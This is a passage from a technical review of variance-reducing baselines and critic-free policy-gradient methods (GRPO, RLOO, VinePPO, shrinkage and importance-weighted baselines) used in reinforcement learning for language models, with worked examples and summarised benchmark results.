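This baseline includes each response's own reward. In a plain group mean, including it shrinks every advantage by the same factor. With length weights, the factor is one minus the response's share of the group's tokens, which is 0.9 for the short response in the example and 0.7 for each long one. The advantages of long responses therefore shrink more, which slightly biases the gradient. Leaving each response out of its own baseline would remove the bias.

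To test the baseline, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions and then trained it with either the length-weighted baseline or GRPO's advantages. They used eight responses per question and made one update per batch. With a single attempt per question, the model trained with the length-weighted baseline scored 68.5 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 68.0 for GRPO. It scored 50.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 50.2, and 95.3 on MATH-500, compared with 95.1.

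Those results are a tie. The largest gap was on AIME 2025 with sixteen attempts, where the length-weighted baseline solved 85.3 per cent of the questions at least once and GRPO solved 81.3 per cent, a difference of about one question out of thirty. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline. Hao and colleagues did not measure the variance of the gradient, but they found that their policy stayed closer to its starting point, with about as much randomness in its output.

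It is unclear whether response length should raise or lower the baseline. Han and Hu expect b* to lie above the mean, because longer responses have score vectors with larger norms and, in their view, tend to earn higher rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers were longer than its correct ones, which would suggest a lower baseline, but that comparison mixes different questions. The baseline depends only on how length and reward vary among responses to the same prompt.

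### A separate baseline at each token position

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, derive a different baseline for each position in the response. The exact solution involves the inner products between the gradients of every pair of tokens, which would take far too much memory. They simplify it in three steps:

1. They assume that the token gradients within a response point in similar directions and that the advantages along it tend to share a sign. The interactions between tokens then reduce to one weight per response, the sum of the squared lengths of its token gradients.
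2. At position t, they add up only the first t tokens. This assumes that the remaining part of the sum is about the same for every response to the prompt.
3. They replace each token's gradient with its gradient with respect to the network's raw scores for the vocabulary. Its squared length is 1 − 2π(y_t) + Σ_v π(v)², where v runs over all possible next tokens. The network has already computed these probabilities, so this takes no extra backward pass.

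Let W_{i,t} be the resulting sum for response i. With a terminal reward, the baseline at position t is

B_t = Σᵢ Rᵢ W_{i,t} / Σᵢ W_{i,t}

Responses that have already ended drop out of both sums.

Unlikely tokens get much larger weights than likely ones. If the first token has two possible values, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the common one has a weight of 0.0002 and the rare one 1.96. When one response in a group of sixteen opens with the rare token, its own reward makes up more than 99 per cent of the baseline at that position. Its advantage there is almost zero, so the unusual opening gets hardly any credit or blame. Li and colleagues describe the bias from including a response's own reward as negligible and of order 1/K. The bias is far larger in this example, though it fades as the weights build up over later tokens.

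The two approximations also conflict, because Hao and colleagues assume that token gradients are nearly perpendicular, while Li and colleagues assume that they point in similar directions. Li and colleagues report that longer responses in a group had smaller total weights, which would undermine length weighting. But they calculated those weights with their own approximation, so the true gradients could behave differently.

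They compared several baselines on mathematics problems, using Qwen3-8B-Base for ordinary written solutions and Qwen2.5-7B for solutions that could run Python code over up to five turns. The scores are the highest that each run reached, averaged over 32 attempts per question:

| Baseline | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2025, text | AIME 2024, Python | AIME 2025, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
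| Leave-one-out | 29.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Length-weighted | 35.3 | 27.3 | 29.9 | 20.8 |
| Approximate b*, one per prompt | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| Token-level | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

The token-level baseline has a large lead with Python because its training stayed stable. The other four runs collapsed within about 100 steps, as the gradient suddenly grew and accuracy fell. SimpleTIR, which stabilises training by discarding invalid episodes, reached 37.9 and 26.7 per cent before it also collapsed. Removing faulty episodes may therefore achieve most of what the token-level baseline does in this setting.

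Li and colleagues also report that groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 with their baseline, and used 66 to 68 per cent fewer tokens. This would be a substantial saving if it holds for other models and tasks. Their plots also show lower gradient variance, but they estimated the variance with the same approximation that the baseline uses, so the plots don't independently confirm the reduction.

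### Shrinking towards the batch mean

With four responses per prompt, the leave-one-out baseline averages only three rewards and is a noisy estimate of μ. In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein showed that when one estimates three or more means at once, pulling the estimates towards a common value can reduce their total error. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, apply this idea to the prompts in a batch. Their baseline is

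b = (1 − λ) × (mean of the other responses to this prompt) + λ × (mean over the other prompts)

Stein's result assumes normally distributed data. For rewards of any distribution, Zeng and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared error comes from

λ = [(n − 1)/n] × v/(v + s)

where n is the number of prompts, v is the average sampling variance of the leave-one-out mean, and s is the variance of the true success rates across prompts. Noisy estimates call for more shrinkage, and prompts of very different difficulty call for less.

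Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with four responses each, and the policy's success rate is 0.3 on half of the prompts and 0.7 on the other half. The reward variance is 0.21 on every prompt, so v = 0.21/3 = 0.07. Each success rate is 0.2 from the mean, so s = 0.2² = 0.04. This gives λ = 0.63.

For a response to one of the harder prompts, if the other three responses are all wrong, the leave-one-out baseline is 0 and the shrinkage baseline is 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.31, close to the true 0.3. If one of the other three is correct, shrinkage moves the baseline from 0.33 to 0.44, further from 0.3. Shrinkage still reduces the mean squared error from 0.07 to 0.026.

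The gain for the gradient is smaller, because most of the noise comes from the response's own reward. The mean squared multiplier falls by 16 per cent, from 0.21 + 0.07 = 0.28 to 0.236. With sixteen responses per prompt, it would fall by less than 2 per cent.

Shrinkage makes the baseline a biased estimate of μ but does not bias the gradient. Zeng and colleagues leave each response out of its prompt's mean and calculate λ from the other prompts, so the baseline never uses the response's own reward.

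In practice, one has to estimate v and s from the rewards. Zeng and colleagues compute s from the spread of the observed prompt means, which already includes the sampling noise that v measures. Counting this noise twice makes the shrinkage too weak. In the example, their formula would give a λ of about 0.36 instead of 0.63, but this still halves the baseline's squared error.

The most convincing evidence is a direct measurement of gradient error. Zeng and colleagues generated 256 responses to each of 128 questions with Qwen3-4B-Base and treated the gradient from all of them as the truth. They then drew small batches of 64 questions and measured the squared distance between each batch's gradient and the true one. Compared with the leave-one-out baseline, shrinkage reduced this distance as follows:

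| Responses per question | Reduction in baseline error | Reduction in gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 5.7% |

As the calculation suggests, the gradient improves much less than the baseline, and the benefit shrinks as groups grow. Reducing the gradient's variance by 8.6 per cent has about the same effect as using a 9 per cent larger batch. Zeng and colleagues also report reductions of 11 to 67 per cent over whole training runs, but the two baselines had produced different policies in those comparisons, which may explain part of the difference.

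Shrinkage also raised task scores. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with five random seeds per setting. With two responses per question, shrinkage scored 55.2 per cent, against 54.8 for the best of the other critic-free baselines. The scores were 57.3 against 56.5 with four responses, and 58.9 against 58.3 with eight. Shrinkage also improved accuracy over the leave-one-out baseline by a relative 2.3 to 5.5 per cent on competition mathematics with larger models, and by 4.8 to 15.2 per cent on logic puzzles. These runs used the same algorithm and changed only the baseline, so they are a fairer test of the baseline than a comparison with GRPO.

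### Blending in past rewards

*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses rewards from earlier batches to improve the baseline. A prompt may not come up again for a long time, so the method groups similar prompts into clusters and keeps a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster.

The baseline is a weighted average of the cluster's past mean and the group's current mean. The weight w on the past falls as the past mean's estimated standard error rises. The method blends the past and current variances with the same weights, takes the square root, and divides by the result instead of by the group's standard deviation.

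Chang and colleagues designed this for groups whose rewards are all equal. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, the cluster has a past mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21, and w is 0.8. The baseline is then 0.24 and the blended standard deviation is 0.41, so every response gets an advantage of −0.59 instead of the zero it would get under GRPO.

Such updates are useful because the score vectors average to zero, so moving away from wrong responses means moving, on average, towards right ones. But they do not add to the expected gradient. Before any division, an independent historical baseline gives the same expected gradient as the leave-one-out baseline, but gets some of it from uniform groups, whereas the leave-one-out baseline gets all of it from mixed groups. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is still nothing to learn from if neither the group nor its cluster has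 ever had a success.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests:

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 |
| Past and current rewards in equal parts | 43.7 |
| Weight based only on the variance of past rewards | 49.1 |
| Weight based only on the number of past rewards | 49.7 |
| Weight based on the standard error | 51.7 |

How one mixes in past rewards clearly matters, since weighting past and current rewards equally did worse than GRPO. A more accurate baseline may not explain the gain of 6.2 points, because the method also changes the division by the standard deviation, which alters how much each prompt counts. The stored averages also retain very little of the past, since each new batch replaces nine tenths of a cluster's average at the update rate that Chang and colleagues report. They do not assume that the resulting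 gradient is unbiased.

### When an older policy wrote the responses

The discussion so far has assumed that the policy being updated also generated the responses, but in practice they often come from a different policy. PPO and GRPO can make several updates from one batch, and the policy has already changed after the first. Asynchronous systems keep generating text while training continues, so their responses may be many updates old. Han and Hu point out that even with identical parameters, the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that computes gradients.

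Hao and colleagues tested the effect of reusing samples by training with GRPO on batches of 256 questions. Single-attempt accuracy was 55.4 per cent on AIME 2024 and 38.4 per cent on AIME 2025 with one update per batch, and 53.5 and 36.2 per cent with two. These differences are larger than those between the length-weighted baseline and GRPO. But the run with two updates also had a small bonus for randomness, so reuse may not explain the whole gap.

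The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by an importance weight, w = π(y)/π_old(y), where π is the current policy and π_old is the policy that generated the response. The average over old responses then equals the true gradient of the current policy. The weighted score vectors still average to zero, so one can subtract a baseline as before.

The weight for a whole response is the product of one ratio per token, so it can become extreme. If each ratio is 1.01, a response of 400 tokens has a weight of about 54. A few responses may then dominate the update. Developers therefore truncate large weights to a maximum, mask responses with extreme weights, or clip all weights to a range.

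Once the weights are limited, the weighted score vectors no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the expected gradient. In the earlier example with two responses, suppose the old policy chose the better one half the time and the current policy chooses it with probability 0.8. Before limiting, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the score vectors are 0.2 and −0.8. Their products, 0.32 and −0.32, average to zero.

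Truncating the weights at 1.2 changes the products to 0.24 and −0.32, which average −0.04. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected update is 0.12, less than the true gradient of 0.16. Adding 10 to both rewards, making them 11 and 10, changes the expected update to −0.28, so training makes the better response less likely.

Han and Hu solve this by estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score vector:

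E[R f(w) ∇log π(y)] − E[R] E[f(w) ∇log π(y)]

Here f(w) is the truncated weight, and the averages are over responses from the old policy. In the example, the covariance is 0.14 for either pair of rewards. Truncation still introduces some bias, but adding a constant to the rewards no longer changes the covariance. Without truncation, the covariance equals the true gradient.

### Group means and score centering

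One can estimate the covariance of two quantities by subtracting the mean from either one. The group-mean baseline subtracts the average reward of the sampled responses from each reward. Score centering, which Han and Hu credit to Marek and Ryabinin (2026), instead subtracts the expected value of the weighted score vector from that vector.

When each whole response has one weight, subtracting the group mean from the rewards makes it unnecessary to center the score vectors, which would require an average over all possible responses that nobody can compute. The differences Rᵢ − R̄ add up to zero, so subtracting the same vector from every score vector leaves the estimate unchanged. Dividing the sum of the weighted score vectors by K − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the covariance between the reward and the score vector.

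PPO and GRPO use a separate weight for each token. These weights are far less extreme, but they correct only for the choice of the next token, not for the earlier text, which the old policy also generated. Even without a limit on their size, they give the gradient of an approximate objective. Han and Hu note that improving this objective makes the new policy better than the one that generated the responses, which may be worse than the policy being trained.

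When token weights are limited, subtracting the group's mean reward no longer removes all of the bias. The expected weighted score vector now depends on the text so far, so its total over a response varies between responses. Subtracting the mean cancels only the part of this total that all responses share, leaving a bias equal to the covariance between the reward and the total.

Score centering removes that bias by subtracting, at each position, the average weighted score vector over all possible next tokens. This average is feasible to compute because it is a sum over the vocabulary. Any fixed baseline then gives an unbiased estimate of the limited objective's gradient, even with a single response per prompt. A baseline exactly equal to μ gives lower variance than the group mean, by an amount that falls roughly as 1/K², but a baseline far from the best value can give much higher variance.

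Han and Hu therefore recommend the group mean alone for whole-response weights, and score centering for limited token weights, with or without the group mean. Their analysis is theoretical, so it does not measure the bias in real training, which should be small when most ratios are close to 1 and the limits rarely apply. The analysis also assumes that the limit depends only on the ratio. PPO's clipping also depends on the sign of the advantage, so the results do not carry over to it exactly.

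### The best baseline for weighted samples

Importance weights also change which baseline minimises the variance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, derive

b* = E[w² q R] / E[w² q]

where the averages are again over old responses. If all score vectors have the same length, this becomes E[w²R]/E[w²]. The weights are squared because a response with twice the weight contributes four times as much to the mean squared size of the estimate.

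Suppose half of the old responses are correct, and correct ones have a weight of 1.5 and wrong ones 0.5. The current policy's success rate is then 0.75, but the best baseline is 1.125/1.25 = 0.9. With score vectors of equal length, the mean squared multiplier, now including the weight, is:

| Baseline | Value | Mean squared multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.125 |
| Mean reward of the old responses | 0.5 | 0.313 |
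| Mean reward of the current policy | 0.75 | 0.141 |
| Best baseline | 0.9 | 0.113 |

The ordinary group mean estimates the old policy's success rate, and here it leaves almost three times as much noise as the best baseline.

Huang and colleagues' method for asynchronous training, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), combines the best baseline with a variable learning rate. The learning rate depends on the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted responses that would give a similarly noisy average. If fifteen responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 10, the effective sample size is only 5.4. VCPO divides the current effective sample size by its usual value for fresh responses, then multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result.

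VCPO computes q exactly, without a second backward pass. For each response, it measures the length of the gradient and adds the gradient to two running totals, one weighted by wR and the other by w. At the end, it calculates b* and subtracts b* times the second total from the first. This requires memory for a second gradient, but Huang and colleagues say the extra running time is negligible.

The calculated baseline includes each response's own reward. If one response has a very large weight, the baseline nearly equals that response's reward, so its advantage is close to zero. This prevents a single response from dominating the update, but it also biases the gradient.

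Huang and colleagues developed the method after studying how asynchronous training fails. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with responses up to ten updates old and truncated the whole-response weights at 8, which had delayed collapse the longest of the truncation and masking methods they tried. The effective sample size fell first, then the current policy moved sharply away from the one generating the responses, and accuracy dropped.

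VCPO remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old, on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On a long mathematics task with tools, it used responses up to two updates old and matched the best AIME 2025 accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Training with truncation alone collapsed at the same delay. The time saved comes from generating and training in parallel, which VCPO makes possible by keeping training stable. This comparison does not measure the baseline's separate contribution, because VCPO also changes the learning rate.

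Li and colleagues found a similar limit when truncating or masking token-level importance weights. Both methods made GRPO more stable on ordinary written solutions but failed to keep it stable when the model could run Python. The token-level baseline was stable in both settings without importance weights, even though the generating and training software still assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In these runs, lowering variance did more for stability than correcting the mismatch.

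## The argument that one final reward makes the critic unnecessary

The rewards for a group of responses show how well the policy does on a prompt, but not which half-written responses are going well. A critic tries to predict both. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that training on human preferences doesn't need predictions for half-written responses. In their view, PPO was designed for policies that start from random behaviour and that a single large update can ruin. A language model that already writes fluent text is much less vulnerable to such updates.

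### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The reward model scores only the finished response. Earlier tokens carry only their pieces of the KL penalty, which Ahmadian and colleagues do not regard as meaningful rewards.
2. Appending a token is deterministic, so one can treat the whole response as a single action.
3. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the variance of the gradient is already low.
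4. Bootstrapping lowers variance but adds bias. If the variance is already low, this is a bad trade.

By this argument, REINFORCE on whole responses should do as well as PPO or better. It also needs one fewer model in memory, because PPO keeps a critic as well as the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

Ahmadian and colleagues use the premise about probability to answer an old objection, that REINFORCE is too noisy for generating text. They say the researchers who repeatedly found this had started from random or weak models. To show how a fine-tuned model differs, they measured the next-token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. After the first token of a response, the most probable token had about 60 per cent of the probability, and the top sixteen had more than 90 per cent, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

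### The experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to answer users in dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They also trained Llama-7B on the dialogues. Within each of these three settings, all the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model.

The first experiments changed parts of PPO on the Llama dialogue task. The reward was highest with λ at 1 and fell with each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0). Removing clipping did no harm and may have helped slightly. In all three settings, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, which suggests that the policy changed little between updates.

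They then compared complete methods. One of them, which they call vanilla policy gradient, is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or probability ratios. It keeps a learned baseline for every prefix but never bootstraps. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with reference summaries, or with the dialogue responses that people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won:

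| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With about 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. RLOO learns from several responses per prompt at each step, which may explain part of its lead. REINFORCE with a moving average lacks this advantage, and its lead over PPO was smaller, at 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

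Some results fit the theory less well. On the Pythia dialogues, RLOO did worse with four responses than with two, even though four responses give a less noisy gradient. DPO, which does not use reinforcement learning, beat single-sample REINFORCE on both dialogue tasks.

### How good was the PPO run?

PPO's 32.0 per cent win rate on the Llama dialogues looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied in one sentence that stretching too hard can cause soreness or injury. The RLOO models also explained the cause and suggested stretching gradually. GPT-4 chose the more helpful response, so such short replies would usually lose.

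The judge's preferences do not explain the whole gap, because PPO also earned the lowest rewards from the reward model used to train it. Poor tuning is a likely cause. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and used the lower one, so an even lower rate may have worked better.

PPO depends heavily on such details. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, documented more than twenty of them while reproducing an earlier OpenAI experiment on TL;DR. One is to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time, so PPO's ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each, and PPO's win rate rose with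 model size. GPT-3.5 was the judge, so these win rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

*REBEL* (2024), which trains the policy by regression on differences in reward, gives a closer comparison. For TL;DR at 6.9 billion parameters, it lists win rates of 77.6 per cent for PPO, taken from other work, and 77.9 per cent for RLOO, which Ahmadian and colleagues reported. The two figures come from different training runs, so they do not establish an exact tie, but they suggest that good tuning removes most or all of the ten-point gap on summaries.

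RLOO's result has held up. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) describes an implementation of RLOO that started from Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned and reward models. With two responses per prompt, the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 78.7 per cent of comparisons on TL;DR, more than the 74.2 per cent in the original experiments. Hugging Face calls RLOO competitive with PPO and reports that it used 50 to 70 per cent less GPU memory and ran two to three times as fast.

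The same tests support the claim that the policy moves slowly, but they also show a problem with clipping. Hugging Face's RLOO clips the probability ratio of the whole response, which removed the gradient for 20 to 40 per cent of the data. The figure for PPO, which clips each token separately, was about 3 per cent. Taking more gradient steps per batch hardly changed how much of the data RLOO clipped, so Hugging Face attributes the clipping to rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. That is plausible, since independent errors of 5 per cent per token add up to about 35 per cent over fifty tokens, which is above the clipping limit of 20 per cent.

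*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest later comparison. It reports more than 3,500 training runs on TL;DR and the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with the same computing budget for tuning each algorithm. It calls the earlier hyperparameter search "somewhat limited", but it also ranks REINFORCE with a baseline and GRPO among the best methods, ahead of PPO.

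In two of their three settings, PPO worked best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the lowest rate that Ahmadian and colleagues had tried. REINFORCE with a baseline worked best at that rate in all three, so a wider search in 2024 might have helped both methods. The ranking is only approximate. The policies had 2 billion parameters, the win rates came from 200 prompts, and the judge model was correct about 70 per cent of the time. On these tasks, with fairly short responses, the evidence supports the claim that critic-free training matches PPO, but not the largest margins in the original table.

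### What a final reward leaves open

The premises about final rewards and deterministic transitions are correct, except that small KL penalties also apply during the response. They justify treating the response as one action, but they do not make every prefix equally likely to lead to success. Appending a token has a fixed effect on the text, but the policy still samples the remaining tokens, and its chance of success changes whenever it picks a token that affects the outcome.

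The board game Go has both properties, since each move has a fixed effect on the board and the result comes only at the end. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlphaGo nevertheless had a value network that predicted the outcome from a position.

The expected reward can change from token to token even when the only reward comes at the end. Mishra and colleagues show that the advantage of a token is R − V(s_t). They then replace V(s_t) with V(s_0), the expected reward at the prompt, because every prefix begins with the same prompt. This replacement is a choice of baseline that a final reward does not require.

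A two-token response shows the difference. The first token commits the policy to the right method (reward 1) or the wrong one (reward 0), with probability 1/2 each. The second token is "so" or "thus", also with probability 1/2 each, and does not affect the reward. The policy has two parameters, the log-odds of the right method and the log-odds of "so". The true gradient is 1/4 for the first parameter and 0 for the second.

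A prompt-level baseline is 1/2 for both tokens. A prefix baseline is 1/2 for the first token. For the second, it is 1 after the right method and 0 after the wrong one. Each sampled response then gives the following gradient estimates:

| Response | Reward | Method parameter, either baseline | Wording parameter, prompt baseline | Wording parameter, prefix baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, "so" | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
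| Right method, "thus" | 1 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Wrong method, "so" | 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Wrong method, "thus" | 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |

Both baselines are unbiased, since the gradient estimates for the wording average to zero in each case. But the prefix baseline gives the exact gradient from a single response, while the prompt baseline makes each response's wording more or less likely even though the true gradient for wording is zero.

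The noise grows with the length of the response. Suppose the method is followed by 399 such choices of wording, each with its own parameter. With the prompt baseline, the noise has a mean squared norm of 399/16, while the squared norm of the true gradient is still 1/16. Averaging over 399 responses would only make the two equal, and a larger group would reduce the noise further without removing its source.

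### How much concentration helps

The premise about concentrated probability matters here because real models do not split probability evenly at every word. If the policy chose "so" with probability 0.99 each time, the 399 wording choices would produce only about a twenty-fifth as much noise. Averaging over sixteen responses would then reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

The probabilities that Ahmadian and colleagues measured are much less extreme. A token's gradient with respect to the network's raw scores has a mean squared length of 1 − Σπ(v)², where v runs over the vocabulary. This is almost 1 for 32,000 equally likely tokens and still 0.5 for two. If the most probable token has an average probability of 0.6, the average squared length is between 0.4 and 0.64, because Σπ(v)² is at most the largest probability and at least its square.

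Concentrating the probability on a few tokens therefore reduces this source of noise by about half. Removing it requires near-certainty about the next token, which a model may have at many positions but not at every one. Pretraining probably helps more by giving REINFORCE successes to reinforce, since a weak model seldom writes anything that earns a good reward, while a fine-tuned model produces good responses from the start.

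### Bootstrapping and prefix baselines

The experiment with λ is good evidence against bootstrapping, at least with critics like the one used there. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.95 to 1 for PPO on mathematics problems, and also found that 1 worked best. But the λ experiment does not show that the critic is unnecessary, because every run had one. Even in the best run, the critic still supplied a baseline for each prefix.

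Vanilla policy gradient keeps the learned prefix baseline but drops bootstrapping and clipping, and its win rates were 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points higher than PPO's. Also replacing the learned baseline with a moving average added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Most of REINFORCE's lead over PPO therefore appeared while the critic was still in use. Clipping made little difference in the separate tests, so bootstrapping is the likelier cause, though poor tuning of PPO could also account for much of the gap.

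The small differences in the second comparison are compatible with no effect, so a learned prefix baseline was no better than one average over all prompts. This is surprising, because an accurate critic would predict which prompts tend to earn high rewards and which responses are on course for one, and a moving average does neither. Either this extra information helped little on these tasks, or the critic had not learned it. RLOO's higher win rates suggest that information about the prompt was useful, but its additional responses may also explain them. The experiment is evidence against that particular critic, and measuring how much accurate prefix values help would require a way to obtain them.

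### Sampling the value of a prefix

Kazemnejad and colleagues obtain prefix values without training a network. Text makes this easy, because one can feed a partial response back into the policy and let it finish as many times as one likes. Simulated robots and games often cannot restart from the middle of an episode. Their method, VinePPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a response and divide it into reasoning steps, at line breaks or punctuation.
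2. From the start of each step, sample K new continuations with the current policy. The default is K = 9.
3. Take the average reward of those continuations as the value of that prefix.
4. Give every token in a step the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. For the last step, the actual reward replaces the value after it.
5. Update the policy as in PPO, but only on the original response. The continuations serve only to estimate values.

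The advantage has the same form as GAE at λ = 0, the setting that did worst in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. But here the gradient is unbiased for any K, because each value is an average of real outcomes under the current policy, without a critic's systematic errors.

One algebra problem, for example, asked for the x for which f(x) = 4, but the policy started calculating f(4). That step had an advantage of −0.6, and every later step had an advantage of 0 because the solution could no longer succeed. RLOO or GRPO would have given every step of this failed response the same negative advantage. Most steps in the sampled solutions had an advantage close to zero, like the words "so" and "thus" in the two-token example.

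The estimates are noisy. With nine continuations, the estimate for a prefix with a true value of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.17. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions had advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. If the value between the two steps was underestimated by chance, the first advantage would be too low and the second too high.

#### How accurate the critic was

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the accuracy of PPO's critic by sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step and treating their average reward as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of that value at first, but 65 per cent were by the end of training. VinePPO's estimates were that close 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

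This measure overstates the accuracy of both methods, because it depends mainly on prefixes whose outcome is almost certain. An average of nine outcomes can never fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO could score so well only because many prefixes almost always led to success or almost always led to failure.

A second test is more relevant to deciding which steps deserve credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method gave its highest value to the best one. The critic's accuracy was close to chance for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO usually identified the best step.

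The critic's predictions explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in the true values, which is usually considered a sign of good training. A critic can achieve this by telling easy problems from hard ones and promising solutions from hopeless ones, yet still miss the small differences between one step and the next. This critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memory for early steps because they resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied. Other researchers have since tried to improve the critic instead of replacing it.

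#### Gains and costs

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on MATH and GSM8K, using PPO, VinePPO, RLOO and GRPO. Each method used 64 responses per question over the whole run, eight at a time. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH, the harder dataset. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, and stayed closer to the reference model at a given accuracy. One reason may be that VinePPO leaves steps with zero advantage out of the update.

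Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO carefully, tuning the settings for PPO and then using them unchanged for VinePPO. But the two methods differ in more than the baseline. PPO at λ = 1 uses the single observed reward, while VinePPO replaces it with an average of nine outcomes, except at the last step. If a step leaves the value of the prefix unchanged at v, PPO's multiplier for that step would have a mean square of v(1 − v), even with an exact critic. VinePPO's multiplier is the difference between two averages of nine, so its mean square is 2v(1 − v)/9, less than a quarter as large. Some of VinePPO's gain may come from this averaging.

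The extra sampling is expensive. For a solution of ten equal steps, nine continuations from every step amount to between 40 and 50 full-length responses. Fast generation software keeps the delay much smaller than that:

| Model, trained on MATH | PPO, seconds per update step | VinePPO, seconds per update step | Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
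| 1.1 billion parameters | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| 7 billion parameters | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with one another. For the smaller model, a ninth as many steps at the average step times would cut the time by a factor of only 1.9, so the reported factor of 3.0 implies that VinePPO's early steps were faster than average. VinePPO also saves the 112 gigabytes of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser need.

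Using more continuations improved accuracy. In tests with K = 1, 3 and 9 on the smaller model, K = 9 also gave the fastest progress in elapsed time because each update was better. These results show that values for individual steps can improve training on mathematics with a single final reward. But RLOO and GRPO did not get the same generation budget as VinePPO, so it remains unclear whether computation is better spent on those values or on much larger groups of complete responses.

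### The value-gradient account

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, offer a different explanation of why critic-free training works. They argue that backpropagation already carries the kind of information a critic would supply. A critic predicts the value of a prefix, which is the expected reward from that point, as a single number. Their value gradient describes how that expected reward would change if the model's internal state at that point changed slightly.

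The argument starts from an idealised model in which tokens are continuous. Each new state is a smooth function of the previous one plus random noise, and the reward is also smooth. One can then differentiate the final reward with respect to any earlier state. The average of this derivative over the noise equals the value gradient. If the noise is added to the policy's output, a REINFORCE-style update has the same expected value as one computed from these derivatives.

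Real language models choose discrete tokens, and one cannot differentiate through the choice. But attention, the mechanism by which a transformer reads earlier positions, connects later positions directly to earlier internal states. Backpropagation can follow these connections and misses only the influence that passes through the sampled tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the size of the missing part at each token by

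C √(H / log|V|)

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and C is a constant. The bound is small when the model is nearly certain of the next token. But the choices that decide whether a solution succeeds are often ones where the policy is uncertain, so the approximation may be worst where credit matters most.

A more basic difficulty is that, in real training, backpropagation carries the gradient of the tokens' log-probabilities, multiplied by the advantage. It does not carry the derivative of the reward, which does not exist when a program checks the answers. Following the connections through attention is part of computing the score vector. PPO with a critic does this too, so the account cannot explain why removing the critic does so little harm.

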